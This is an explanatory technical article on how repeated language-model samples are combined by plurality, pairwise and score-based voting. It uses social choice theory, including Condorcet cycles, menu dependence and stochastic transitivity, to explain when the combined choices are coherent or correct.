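# Combining inconsistent language-model samples into coherent choices

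## What it means for a system of samples to be coherent

A large language model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. When asked to choose between options two at a time, it sometimes chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. To deal with this variation, engineers have built systems that draw many answers from a model and combine them into one by a vote, an average, a ranking or a debate. Such a system can vary less than the model itself, but that doesn't guarantee that its choices are consistent with one another. Social choice theorists, who study how individual votes, preferences or judgments combine into collective ones, have worked on this problem since the eighteenth century, with voters in place of samples.

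### Why one prompt gives many outputs

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. Token i gets probability exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called the temperature. A decoder then picks a token, usually by a pseudo-random draw from those probabilities, and appends it to the text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support program has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action, with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

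| Next action | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the program looks up the order in about 64% of runs and escalates the case in about 20%, all for the same customer message. Every later token depends on the ones already written, so two runs that differ at one token may end in different refund decisions.

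On shared servers, answers to the same prompt often vary even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token. Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a score, and that order depends on how many other users' requests the server is processing in the same batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one scores higher. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which 1,000 temperature-zero answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". With software that kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers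 were identical, though in a separate speed test the fixed order raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

That fix has not become standard, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still treats batch-dependent answers as an open problem for anyone who relies on repeatable output. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later versions reject any non-default temperature, and temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier versions.

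### Sample, distribution, system

A statement that "the model prefers A" may therefore be about any of three things.

The first is a sample, which is one answer, choice or ranking drawn from the model at a given prompt and sampling setting. This is what an ordinary user sees.

Each sample is drawn from the model's distribution, which gives the probability of every output the model could produce for that prompt. For a choice between two options, the distribution reduces to one number, the choice probability p(A,B), which is the chance that the model picks A over B when asked once. Nobody observes this number in ordinary use, but researchers estimate it by asking repeatedly. If the model picks A in 14 of 20 samples, the estimate is 0.7. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) points out that studies usually report an aggregate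 preference, while each user receives a single sample, and that a stable aggregate can hide samples that differ a good deal from one another.

The system is whatever procedure collects samples and returns one output. Suppose a program asks a model to choose between A and B 25 times and reports the majority choice. If each sample independently favours A with probability p(A,B) = 0.6, the program favours A about 85% of the time. The model is the same, so the extra steadiness comes from the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many samples into one system output. Social choice theorists define such a rule as a function that assigns an outcome to every possible combination of votes. By the counting method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 such rules, including majority rule, for three voters choosing between two options when ties are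 allowed as outcomes.

### Preferences, rankings and utilities

A preference relation records how the options in each pair compare. In theories of choice, it is usually required to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for every pair, it either prefers one option or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. A relation with both properties is a ranking, possibly with ties.

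A utility function U can represent any ranking of finitely many options by giving each option a number, so that U(A) is greater than U(B) exactly when A ranks above B. For example, U can give each option the number of options ranked below it. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe the same preferences. No utility function can represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, because U(A) would have to be greater than itself.

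A ranking also constrains choices from larger sets. If someone always takes the highest-ranked option available and picks A over B, they may switch to C when it is added, but they have no reason to switch to B. Switching to B would be menu dependence, a change in the choice between two options caused by adding or removing a third. Coherent preferences are choices that fit a single ranking of the options, without cycles or menu dependence. This requirement is demanding because with fifty options, one ranking has to account for the choices in all 1,225 pairs. Coherence is appealing partly because the ranking predicts choices nobody has asked for yet, and partly because an agent with cyclic preferences may pay at each step of a series of trades that returns it to where it began.

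Coherence means different things for a sample, a distribution of samples, and a system. A sample that is a single choice between A and B cannot be incoherent on its own, and a sample that is a full ranking is coherent by construction. For a distribution, one can check whether the majority relation, which ranks A above B if more than half of the samples choose A over B, contains a cycle. A system is coherent if its outputs are coherent when taken together across all the questions users ask it.

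### Repeatable, correct, coherent

Work on language models often uses "consistency" to mean repeatability, which is the easiest of these properties to measure. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) puts each question to a model five times under identical conditions and defines consistency as the share of runs that return the most frequent answer. Four identical answers out of five give 0.8. The measure is calculated separately for each question, so a model could score 1 on "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" even if its answers were A, B and C respectively, which form a cycle.

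Repeatability does not establish correctness either, although the two tend to go together. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares variation in action sequences with the accuracy of final answers across 8,000 runs of agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of actions. Overall, agents that behaved more consistently gave better answers. This pattern did not hold on the hardest tasks, where 52 of the 61 task-model combinations with consistent behaviour were scored as wrong. About 30% of those 52 were right answers in unexpected wording, which leaves roughly 36 real errors. Some of this follows from the definition of a hard task, one on which average correctness fell below 40%, but consistency was still not a reliable sign of correctness on these tasks.

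A model's comparisons can be coherent without being correct. A model that ranks cities by population exactly backwards gets every comparison wrong, but its answers are coherent and may be perfectly repeatable. When the truth is itself an order, a model that gets every comparison right must also be coherent. This is the case for populations, because they are numbers. When there is no fact to match, as with the question of which of two jokes is funnier, it may only be possible to check for coherence.

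Variation between samples is weak evidence of incoherence. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question may be ambiguous, so that different samples reflect different readings, or that the model may be indifferent between the options but forced to pick one. The paper cites an experiment in which GPT-4o chose a neutral option in every comparison once the researchers offered one. To screen out both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear-cut answers, sampled each model 20 times on each question, and had another language model sort the answers into mutually incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question, compared with about 2.4 for a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained on insecure code.

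Current commercial models rarely contradict themselves outright on plain questions, and some of the inconsistency in earlier reports may be ambiguity or indifference. But Graham and colleagues note that a low score does not prove that a model is coherent. Their test compares only answers to the same question, so it would miss a cycle across three different questions.

### How consistent rankings produce a cycle

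In 1785 the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet observed that majority preferences can form a cycle even when no individual voter's preferences do, which is now known as Condorcet's paradox. The same can happen with samples from a model. Suppose each sample is a full ranking of three options, and the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB (best option first) are equally likely. The samples then split on each pair as follows.

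| Pair | ABC | BCA | CAB | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, by 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, by 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, by 2 to 1 |

Every ranking in the table is transitive, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a two-thirds majority. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes. Combining samples can thus produce a cycle in a system's choices even if every sample is internally consistent. Arrow's impossibility theorem generalises this problem, since pairwise majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity, as *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) notes.

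In this case, taking a majority vote over more samples makes a system's answers more repeatable but less coherent. If the system asks about each pair separately and samples a new ranking for each answer, the three answers form a cycle in one third of runs (8/27 in the direction of the table and 1/27 in reverse). With a majority vote over three samples per pair, the share rises to about 42%, and it approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. A system that draws one ranking at random and answers all three questions from it would never produce a cycle, but different runs would follow different rankings.

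Whether real models behave like the example is an empirical question. Chawla and colleagues propose that they do, with each answer following one of several consistent orderings that the model absorbed from the text of millions of authors and the feedback of many annotators. For three options, pairwise frequencies alone cannot show whether they are right, because a model with a circular preference that it followed two times in three would produce the same three numbers.

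### Ways of combining samples

Plurality voting returns the most common answer among the samples. When the samples are reasoned solutions and the vote is over their final answers, the method is called self-consistency, which *Minority Sentinel* (2026) credits to Wang and colleagues. Pairwise voting has the samples compare the options two at a time and takes the majority choice for each pair. Score averaging collects numerical ratings or probabilities and ranks the options by their means. Reranking draws several candidate answers and uses a scorer to choose among them. The scorer is a reward model or judge that assigns numbers to the candidates or compares them in pairs. Pooling over prompts asks the same question in several wordings, or with the options in several orders, and combines the results. In debate, several models or several copies of one model respond to each other's arguments before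 a vote or a judge decides the outcome.

The same samples can yield different winners under different rules. *Compare to Correct* (2026) describes two groups of seven rankings in which A, B and C come first 3, 2 and 2 times, so plurality voting selects A in both, although the pairwise results differ. We can construct such groups by having two samples rank the options BCA and two rank them CBA. If the other three rank them ABC, B beats A by 4 to 3 and C by 5 to 2. If the other three rank them ACB, C beats A by 4 to 3 and B by 5 to 2. Plurality voting misses this difference because it uses only first choices, which are all a language model provides when it returns one final answer per sample.

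Consistency within each sample is thus not enough to make a system coherent, and neither is a large number of samples. The question is which properties of the samples and the aggregation rule together make the system's choices fit a single ranking.

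## Voting over sampled answers to one question

The simplest way to combine samples is to count them. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency as a replacement for greedy decoding, in which a model writes a single solution at temperature zero. Self-consistency has four steps.

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Wang and colleagues did this with a few worked examples, each ending in "The answer is" and the answer.
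2. Sample many solutions at a temperature above zero. They drew 40 per question.
3. Extract the final answer from each solution and discard the reasoning. For arithmetic, a short program took the first number after "The answer is".
4. Count identical answers and return the most frequent one.

Voting should help because there are many ways to go wrong, so faulty solutions should reach different answers while sound ones reach the same answer. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, Google's PaLM model solved 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with voting. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the solution, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%. The weights made little difference because these probabilities were about the same for all solutions.

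The procedure also needs a rule for ties. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found ties for first place in 7.5% of runs on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and in 0.8% of runs on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Breaking ties at random instead of in a fixed order barely changed the paper's results.

### Convergence to the modal answer

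For a fixed prompt and sampling setting, let p(a) be the probability that a single sample ends in answer a. The modal answer has the highest p(a), and its margin γ is the gap between its probability and the runner-up's. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that the vote converges to the modal answer as the number of samples grows if γ > 0.

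Take any rival answer and let D be the number of votes for the modal answer minus the number for the rival. Each sample adds 1, 0 or −1 to D, and on average it adds at least γ. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded terms is likely to stray from its mean. It implies that after K samples, D is zero or negative with probability at most exp(−Kγ²/2). If there are m possible answers, the modal answer has m − 1 rivals, and adding up their chances gives

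P(the vote returns the modal answer) ≥ 1 − (m − 1) · exp(−Kγ²/2).

This bound is conservative. If each of 25 samples is A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise, it guarantees that A wins the vote at least 39% of the time, but the true figure is about 85%. The bound does scale correctly with the margin γ. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that a number of samples proportional to 1/γ² is enough for a reliable vote, and that in the hardest cases 1/γ² samples still leave a substantial chance of failure. Halving the margin therefore roughly quadruples the number of samples required.

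This proof does not depend on whether the answers are correct. *PETS* (2026) defines a "self-consistency rate" as the chance that a vote of a given size returns the same answer as an unlimited vote, so the rate measures only repeatability.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of a majority vote over K samples when a question has two possible answers. If each sample is right with probability ½ + d, the vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Kd²). If each sample is right with probability ½ − d, the vote is wrong with probability at least 1 − exp(−2Kd²). For example, a model that is right 40% of the time is right in only about 15% of 25-sample votes. Without outside information, one generally can't tell which case applies, since a wrong consensus can be as strong as a right one. *Anytime-Valid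 PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that if the model's most common answer is correct on most test questions, larger votes can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on the rest.

A vote on one question also doesn't take the answers to other questions into account. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested this with agents that chose sequences of software tools for 300 tasks, posed in more than one language. In its two comparisons, voting over five runs raised agreement between repeated votes in the same language by 0.078 and 0.071, but agreement across languages by only 0.052 and 0.053.

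### Right answers that lose the vote

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) studied how often the most common answer is wrong when the model can produce the right one. They used a public log of answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The log contains 256 samples per problem at temperature 0.8 from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from Meta. They distinguish coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right, from selection, the task of choosing one answer to return.

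| Measure on MATH-500 | Result |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a single sample | 27% |
| Problems where more than half of the samples are right | 20% |
| Problems where the most frequent answer is right | 45% |
| Problems where at least one sample is right | 88% |

The vote's accuracy levelled off at about 64 samples, and the remaining 192 changed it little. More than half of the vote's successes came from problems on which most samples were wrong but disagreed with one another, as Wang and colleagues had predicted in 2022. For 43% of problems, however, the log contains a right answer that the vote does not return. If the model's most probable answer to one of these problems is wrong, further sampling pushes coverage towards 100% and the vote's accuracy towards zero.

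Coverage probably overstates what the model can do, since one lucky guess in 256 counts as a success. The gap between coverage and the vote's accuracy is smaller for stronger models. On GSM8K, with 10,000 samples per problem, Bay and Yearick found coverage of 100% for both an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, while the vote reached 87% and 97%, respectively.

Voting works less well on difficult multiple-choice questions, because wrong answers are spread over fewer options. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared voting with single samples on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and 65.7% for another. However, these figures don't measure how much the chance fell on each question. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time,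 voting can lower that by at most 10 percentage points.

### When wrong answers agree

Self-consistency depends on wrong answers being scattered, and training models to reason at length could change that. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one doesn't reliably isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually also differ in size and training data. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing their weights. In the full study, eight models, counting each mode separately, answered each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

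Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model's wrong answers are 12, 12, 12 and 15, three of the six possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), by a median of 0.133. For the larger model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487. Several of the individual increases could be due to chance, but the probability also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems the model often got wrong both with and without reasoning.

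This should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the share of problems where the vote was at risk of failing because fewer than half of the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy, with or without reasoning.

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to samples that seem more trustworthy, judged by signs of confidence such as the probability of the answer's tokens or the length of the solution. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, none was significantly better than the plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, only five looked significant, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes gave different answers in only 1.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right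 in 56.3% of those. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high token probability was a sign of error with reasoning on but of correctness with reasoning off. These results cover votes of eight samples, and they don't rule out better use of the same samples. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026), a small scorer trained on features of the whole set of answers beat the plain vote.

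### Overriding the vote

Another approach is to keep the majority answer unless there is strong evidence against it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested this on 150 competition problems from 2025 and 2026 with three openly available reasoning models. They call an override a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression if it does the reverse. The change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of cases, so a method with ten of each has the same accuracy as one that never overrides the vote.

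A vote over 16 samples was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%. This gap of about nine points is much smaller than the one in the MATH-500 log, although the models, problems and sample sizes all differ. When the vote was wrong, at least one sample was right only 43% of the time, so even a perfect choice among the existing samples would have fixed fewer than half of the errors.

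Ma and Zhang next obtained eight more answers for each problem and overrode the vote if at least k of them agreed on a different answer. More reasoning from the same model changed very little and produced no overrides at k = 7 or 8, as one would expect if the new answers come from much the same distribution as the old ones. Running programs written by the model worked better, with 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases at k = 5, and 2.59 rescues and no regressions at k = 6. Answers from a more accurate model rescued more cases, up to 9.04 per 100, but Ma and Zhang did not show that the combination beats the more accurate model on its own.

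### How plurality creates menu dependence

The problem so far has been that the most common answer can be wrong. Plurality voting can also produce incoherent choices when no option is right or wrong. Suppose that, from best to worst, 40% of a model's samples rank three options ABC, 35% rank them BCA and 25% rank them CBA, and that each sample picks its highest-ranked option from those available.

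| Options offered | Share of samples choosing each | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% | A |
| A and B | A 40%, B 60% | B |
| A and C | A 40%, C 60% | C |
| B and C | B 75%, C 25% | B |

The system picks A from the full set but picks B over A by 60 to 40 once C is removed. This is menu dependence, and it arises even though every sample follows a consistent ranking. It doesn't require a Condorcet cycle either, since pairwise majorities here rank B first, C second and A third.

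As with the cycle in the previous section, voting over more samples makes the incoherence appear more regularly. A program that draws one new sample for each question picks A from the three options and B from the pair in 24% of runs (0.4 × 0.6), but with large votes it does so almost every time. A leads B by only five points in the three-way vote, so A needs about 1,700 samples to win more than 99% of the time, while 150 are enough for B in the pair. A developer who tests with small votes may therefore mistake the reversal for noise.

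### Near-duplicates

B and C are next to each other in all three rankings, as one would expect of two versions of the same proposal. Together they have 60% of the first choices, but plurality counts them separately and A wins with 40%.

The same thing can happen with factual questions if the program that extracts answers counts equivalent answers separately. Suppose the correct answer is one half, and 35% of samples write "1/2", 25% write "0.5", and 40% write "2". The vote returns "2", even though 60% of the samples are correct. Converting answers to a standard form before counting them solves the problem here. Wang and colleagues limited their 2022 method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, partly because they had no way to tell whether two free-form answers agree.

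Standard forms don't help when several answers are right. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about cause and effect, such as which variables a researcher should hold fixed to estimate the effect of one thing on another. Often several sets of variables are valid. If valid answers make up 60% of the samples but divide evenly between two sets, each set gets 30% and loses to a single invalid answer with 40%.

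This was common in their experiments. Among 576 groups of samples that contained at least one valid answer, an invalid answer was the sole most frequent one in 226, or 39%. In this domain, a program can check each answer against the causal diagram, so counting votes is not the only option, but no such check exists for a question of taste. Grouping similar options before the vote would give B and C their 60%, but it would not determine which of the two to return, and the outcome would depend on how someone decides which options are similar.

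### Training a model on its own majority answers

Voting requires many samples per question. Developers can avoid this by training the model to give the majority answer the first time. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) cites earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on their own majority answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into test-time reinforcement learning. The method samples 64 answers to a question and treats the most frequent one as the label, so no one has to supply the right answer. It gives a reward of 1 to answers that match the label and 0 to the rest, adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely, and repeats the process with the updated model.

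This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 but lowered it from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. On average, single answers from the trained model were better than 64-sample votes by the original. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, training on questions where its most common answer was correct may have corrected its most common answer on others.

The method can work even when most of the labels are wrong. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The original model's wrong answers varied so much that most didn't match even a wrong label, so they correctly received zero reward. The remaining errors are more harmful. *TRUER* (2026) reports that late in a smaller Qwen model's training on MATH-500, 82% of reward errors were rewards for wrong answers.

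Such rewards can reinforce wrong answers. If the most common answer is wrong, it still becomes the label, training makes it more frequent, and it wins the next vote by more, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under a majority-vote reward the probability of the modal answer approaches 1, whether or not it is right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement among samples grew faster with voted labels than with true ones, without a matching gain in accuracy. In an extreme case from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model trained on science questions ended up answering 0 both to a problem about dissolving sugar and to one about a spinning wheel. Its written reasoning had reached the right result each time, but all its samples gave 0 as the final answer and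 so earned the full reward.

Researchers disagree about how far this limits the method. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested several rewards based on a model's own outputs and found that all of them eventually led to collapse, whatever the training settings. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports more encouraging results for another training method that relies on consensus. Training raised the average share of samples behind the winning answer from 0.68 to 0.81 on AMC, another mathematics contest. It also made the majority answer correct more often, by 2.4 to 3.3 points on four benchmarks, which would not happen if training only made the answers that were already most common more frequent. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it remains unsettled when training without labels works.

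These studies measure accuracy on separate problems, but the same process would affect choices among options. In the A, B and C example, training on the majority answer to each question would push the model towards always picking A from all three and B from the pair. A user who asked each question once would then see the reversal nearly every time, instead of 24% of the time.

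## Pairwise majority voting and what it recovers

In the previous section's example, plurality voting chose A because B and C split the samples that preferred either of them to A. Pairwise majority voting avoids this by asking about two options at a time. For each pair, the system takes an odd number of samples, n, from the model to prevent ties, and keeps the option that most of them choose. From a larger set, it returns the option that wins all its pairwise votes, if there is one. In the example, it returns B both from the full set and from the pair A and B, so the reversal disappears.

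A third option has no effect on the vote between A and B, because the model compares only two options at a time. Cycles are therefore the only remaining source of incoherence. Without them, the votes form a ranking, and the system picks the highest-ranked option from any set.

### What a large vote reveals

As the previous section showed, a majority vote over many samples almost always returns the more likely answer, which is A if the choice probability p(A,B) is above one half and B if it is below. The winner doesn't show how far p(A,B) is from one half, so 0.51 and 0.99 both become a win for A.

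If no choice probability is exactly one half, then with large votes the system prefers A to B exactly when p(A,B) > ½. Its preferences are transitive if p(A,B) > ½ and p(B,C) > ½ always imply p(A,C) > ½. Without ties, this condition is equivalent to weak stochastic transitivity, so large pairwise votes are coherent if and only if the model satisfies it.

Checking the options three at a time is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. The same argument shortens any longer cycle until only three options are left.

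### Exact ties

When p(A,B) is exactly one half, the vote between A and B is a coin flip however many samples the system draws. This does no harm if A and B tie only with each other, since either resulting ranking is acceptable. But if three options all tie, two of the eight possible results are cycles, so the system is incoherent in a quarter of runs. Weak stochastic transitivity still holds in this case, because it requires only that the relation "chosen at least half the time" be a ranking with possible ties (Toyoda, 2026, *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*).

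When options are nearly tied, a small change in choice probabilities can determine whether a model satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives essentially this example. A model chooses A over B 49% of the time, A over C 49% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time. It satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, with B first, C second and A third. If both 49% figures become 50%, the model violates it, because A ties with B and with C although B beats C. Majority votes over many samples then form a cycle in a quarter of runs. At 49%, the votes would eventually settle on the ranking B, C, A, but only after thousands of samples per pair.

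One remedy is to let the system declare a tie whenever the vote is close to even. The range that counts as close narrows as n grows, but more slowly than the sampling error shrinks. In the limit, this system recovers the relation "chosen at least half the time", so its preferences form a ranking if and only if weak stochastic transitivity holds. It can then put tied options in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, to get a ranking without ties.

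### How many samples are enough

Let δ be the smallest gap between any choice probability and one half. With m options there are M = m(m − 1)/2 pairs. As with the two-answer votes in the previous section, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a vote of n samples goes to the less likely option in a given pair to exp(−2nδ²). Adding up this risk over all pairs gives

P(at least one vote goes the wrong way) ≤ M · exp(−2nδ²).

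To keep the risk below ε, it is enough to draw

n ≥ ln(M/ε) / (2δ²)

samples per pair. Toyoda uses the same two steps in a proof about testing for transitivity.

For 50 options, a smallest gap of 0.1 and a 5% risk, the formula gives 506 samples per pair, or about 620,000 in total. Doubling the number of options raises the number of samples per pair only to 576, though there are four times as many pairs. With 50 options, reducing the gap to 0.01 raises it to about 50,500.

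This is more than coherence requires, because some errors still leave a consistent ranking. If B and C are next to each other in the ranking and nearly tied, a wrong result between them only swaps their places. A wrong result between the top and bottom options creates a cycle, since the options in between still link them in the original order.

Developers rarely know δ in advance. A common approach is to assume that a model is transitive and look for evidence against it, but a small sample may not reveal a violation. Toyoda's test assumes instead that weak stochastic transitivity fails, and users conclude that the model is transitive only if the data rule this out. If they accept a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a model transitive, the worst-case rate of this error is near 5% in large samples, for any number of options.

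### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Weak stochastic transitivity has two stricter versions. All three conditions apply when p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half, and they differ in how large p(A,C) must be. The last column uses an example from *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023).

| Grade | Requirement for p(A,C) | If p(A,B) = 0.6 and p(B,C) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one half | At least 0.5 |
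| Moderate | At least the smaller of the two | At least 0.6 |
| Strong | At least the larger of the two | At least 0.8 |

Strong transitivity implies moderate, and moderate implies weak. He and Natenzon use slightly stricter definitions that exclude certain exact equalities, but they note that no finite sample could reveal the difference for moderate transitivity.

Weak transitivity is enough for coherent majorities, but the grade of transitivity affects how many samples the system needs. Weak transitivity allows p(A,C) to be 0.51 even when p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.95. The closest vote is then between the top and bottom options, where an error creates a cycle. Moderate transitivity would require p(A,C) to be at least 0.95. More generally, it prevents any vote from being closer than the closest vote between neighbours in the ranking, and an error between neighbours only swaps them.

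The moderate grade is much more restrictive than the weak one when there are many options. He and Natenzon count the ways of ordering the pairs from most to least one-sided. With three options, moderate transitivity permits four of the six orders that weak transitivity permits. The share is below a quarter with four options and below 1/17 with five. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under strong transitivity, the error in estimating the choice probabilities shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m as the number of options m grows, while the two weaker grades don't permit meaningful estimates.

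### Random utility and Bradley–Terry

Whether a language model satisfies these conditions depends on why its choices vary. A random utility model gives each option a value that changes from sample to sample. The value of A is U(A) = u(A) + e(A), where u(A) is fixed and e(A) is random noise. In each sample, the language model picks the option with the highest value, so p(A,B) is the probability that U(A) is greater than U(B).

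Two versions are especially common, as Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, explain. In Thurstone's model the noise follows a normal distribution. In the Bradley–Terry model it follows a Gumbel distribution, which gives the formula

p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.6, each has odds of 1.5 to 1, so the odds of A over C are 2.25 to 1 and p(A,C) is about 0.69.

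When a language model answers with a single token, the softmax formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with the tokens' scores divided by the temperature in place of the utilities. The model's preferences can still be intransitive, because the scores depend on the whole prompt, and the score for A may differ depending on whether the alternative is B or C. Changing the temperature doesn't fix this, since it doesn't change which of two tokens has the higher score.

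The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models both assume that each option's noise is independent of the others' and drawn from the same distribution. Makhijani and Ugander show that this guarantees weak transitivity. The difference between two such noise terms is as likely to be positive as negative, so the option with the higher fixed utility wins more than half the time.

Strong transitivity follows as well. The difference in noise has the same distribution for every pair, so the choice probability depends only on the gap in fixed utility and rises with it. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, a 2023 paper on random choice, calls such models Fechnerian. If A is above B and B is above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. It is at least as large as either, so p(A,C) is at least as large as p(A,B) and p(B,C).

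### When the noise is correlated or uneven

Correlated noise can break strong transitivity. Si cites a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. Strong transitivity would require the last figure to be at least 84%.

Correlated noise could produce these numbers. Suppose the fixed utilities are 0.28 for KitKat, 0.20 for M&M's and 0 for fruit snacks, with normally distributed noise that is mostly shared between the two chocolates, perhaps because appetite for chocolate varies. The shared noise cancels when someone compares KitKat with M&M's, so the remaining noise might have a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 1 when either chocolate is compared with fruit snacks. Dividing each utility gap by its standard deviation gives 1 for KitKat over M&M's, 0.20 for M&M's over fruit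 snacks and 0.28 for KitKat over fruit snacks. Under the normal distribution, the probabilities of these choices are 84%, 58% and 61%.

The majorities are still coherent in this example. He and Natenzon show that normally distributed noise guarantees moderate transitivity even when it is correlated, as long as no two options have perfectly correlated noise. They also prove that, conversely, any moderately transitive set of choice probabilities fits a model in which choices depend on the utility gap divided by a measure of how different the two options are.

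Independent noise can cause a cycle if its distribution differs between options. *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) gives an example in which A is worth 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 otherwise, B is worth 3 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, and C is always worth 2. All three are worth 2 on average, but B beats C and C beats A with probability 2/3 each, and A beats B with probability 5/9. Makhijani and Ugander cite a proof that with three independent options, the weakest majority in such a cycle cannot exceed about 62%.

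### Mixtures of orderings

Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer follows one of several consistent rankings, drawn at random. This is a mixture of orderings, so the choice probability p(A,B) is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. Every random utility model without ties is also a mixture of orderings, because each draw of the noise puts the options in some order.

Mixtures have to satisfy a condition called the triangle inequality. A single ranking can place A above B, B above C, or C above A, but it can never do all three. At most two of these statements are true in each sample, so their probabilities add up to at most 2. Since p(C,A) = 1 − p(A,C), this gives

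p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1.

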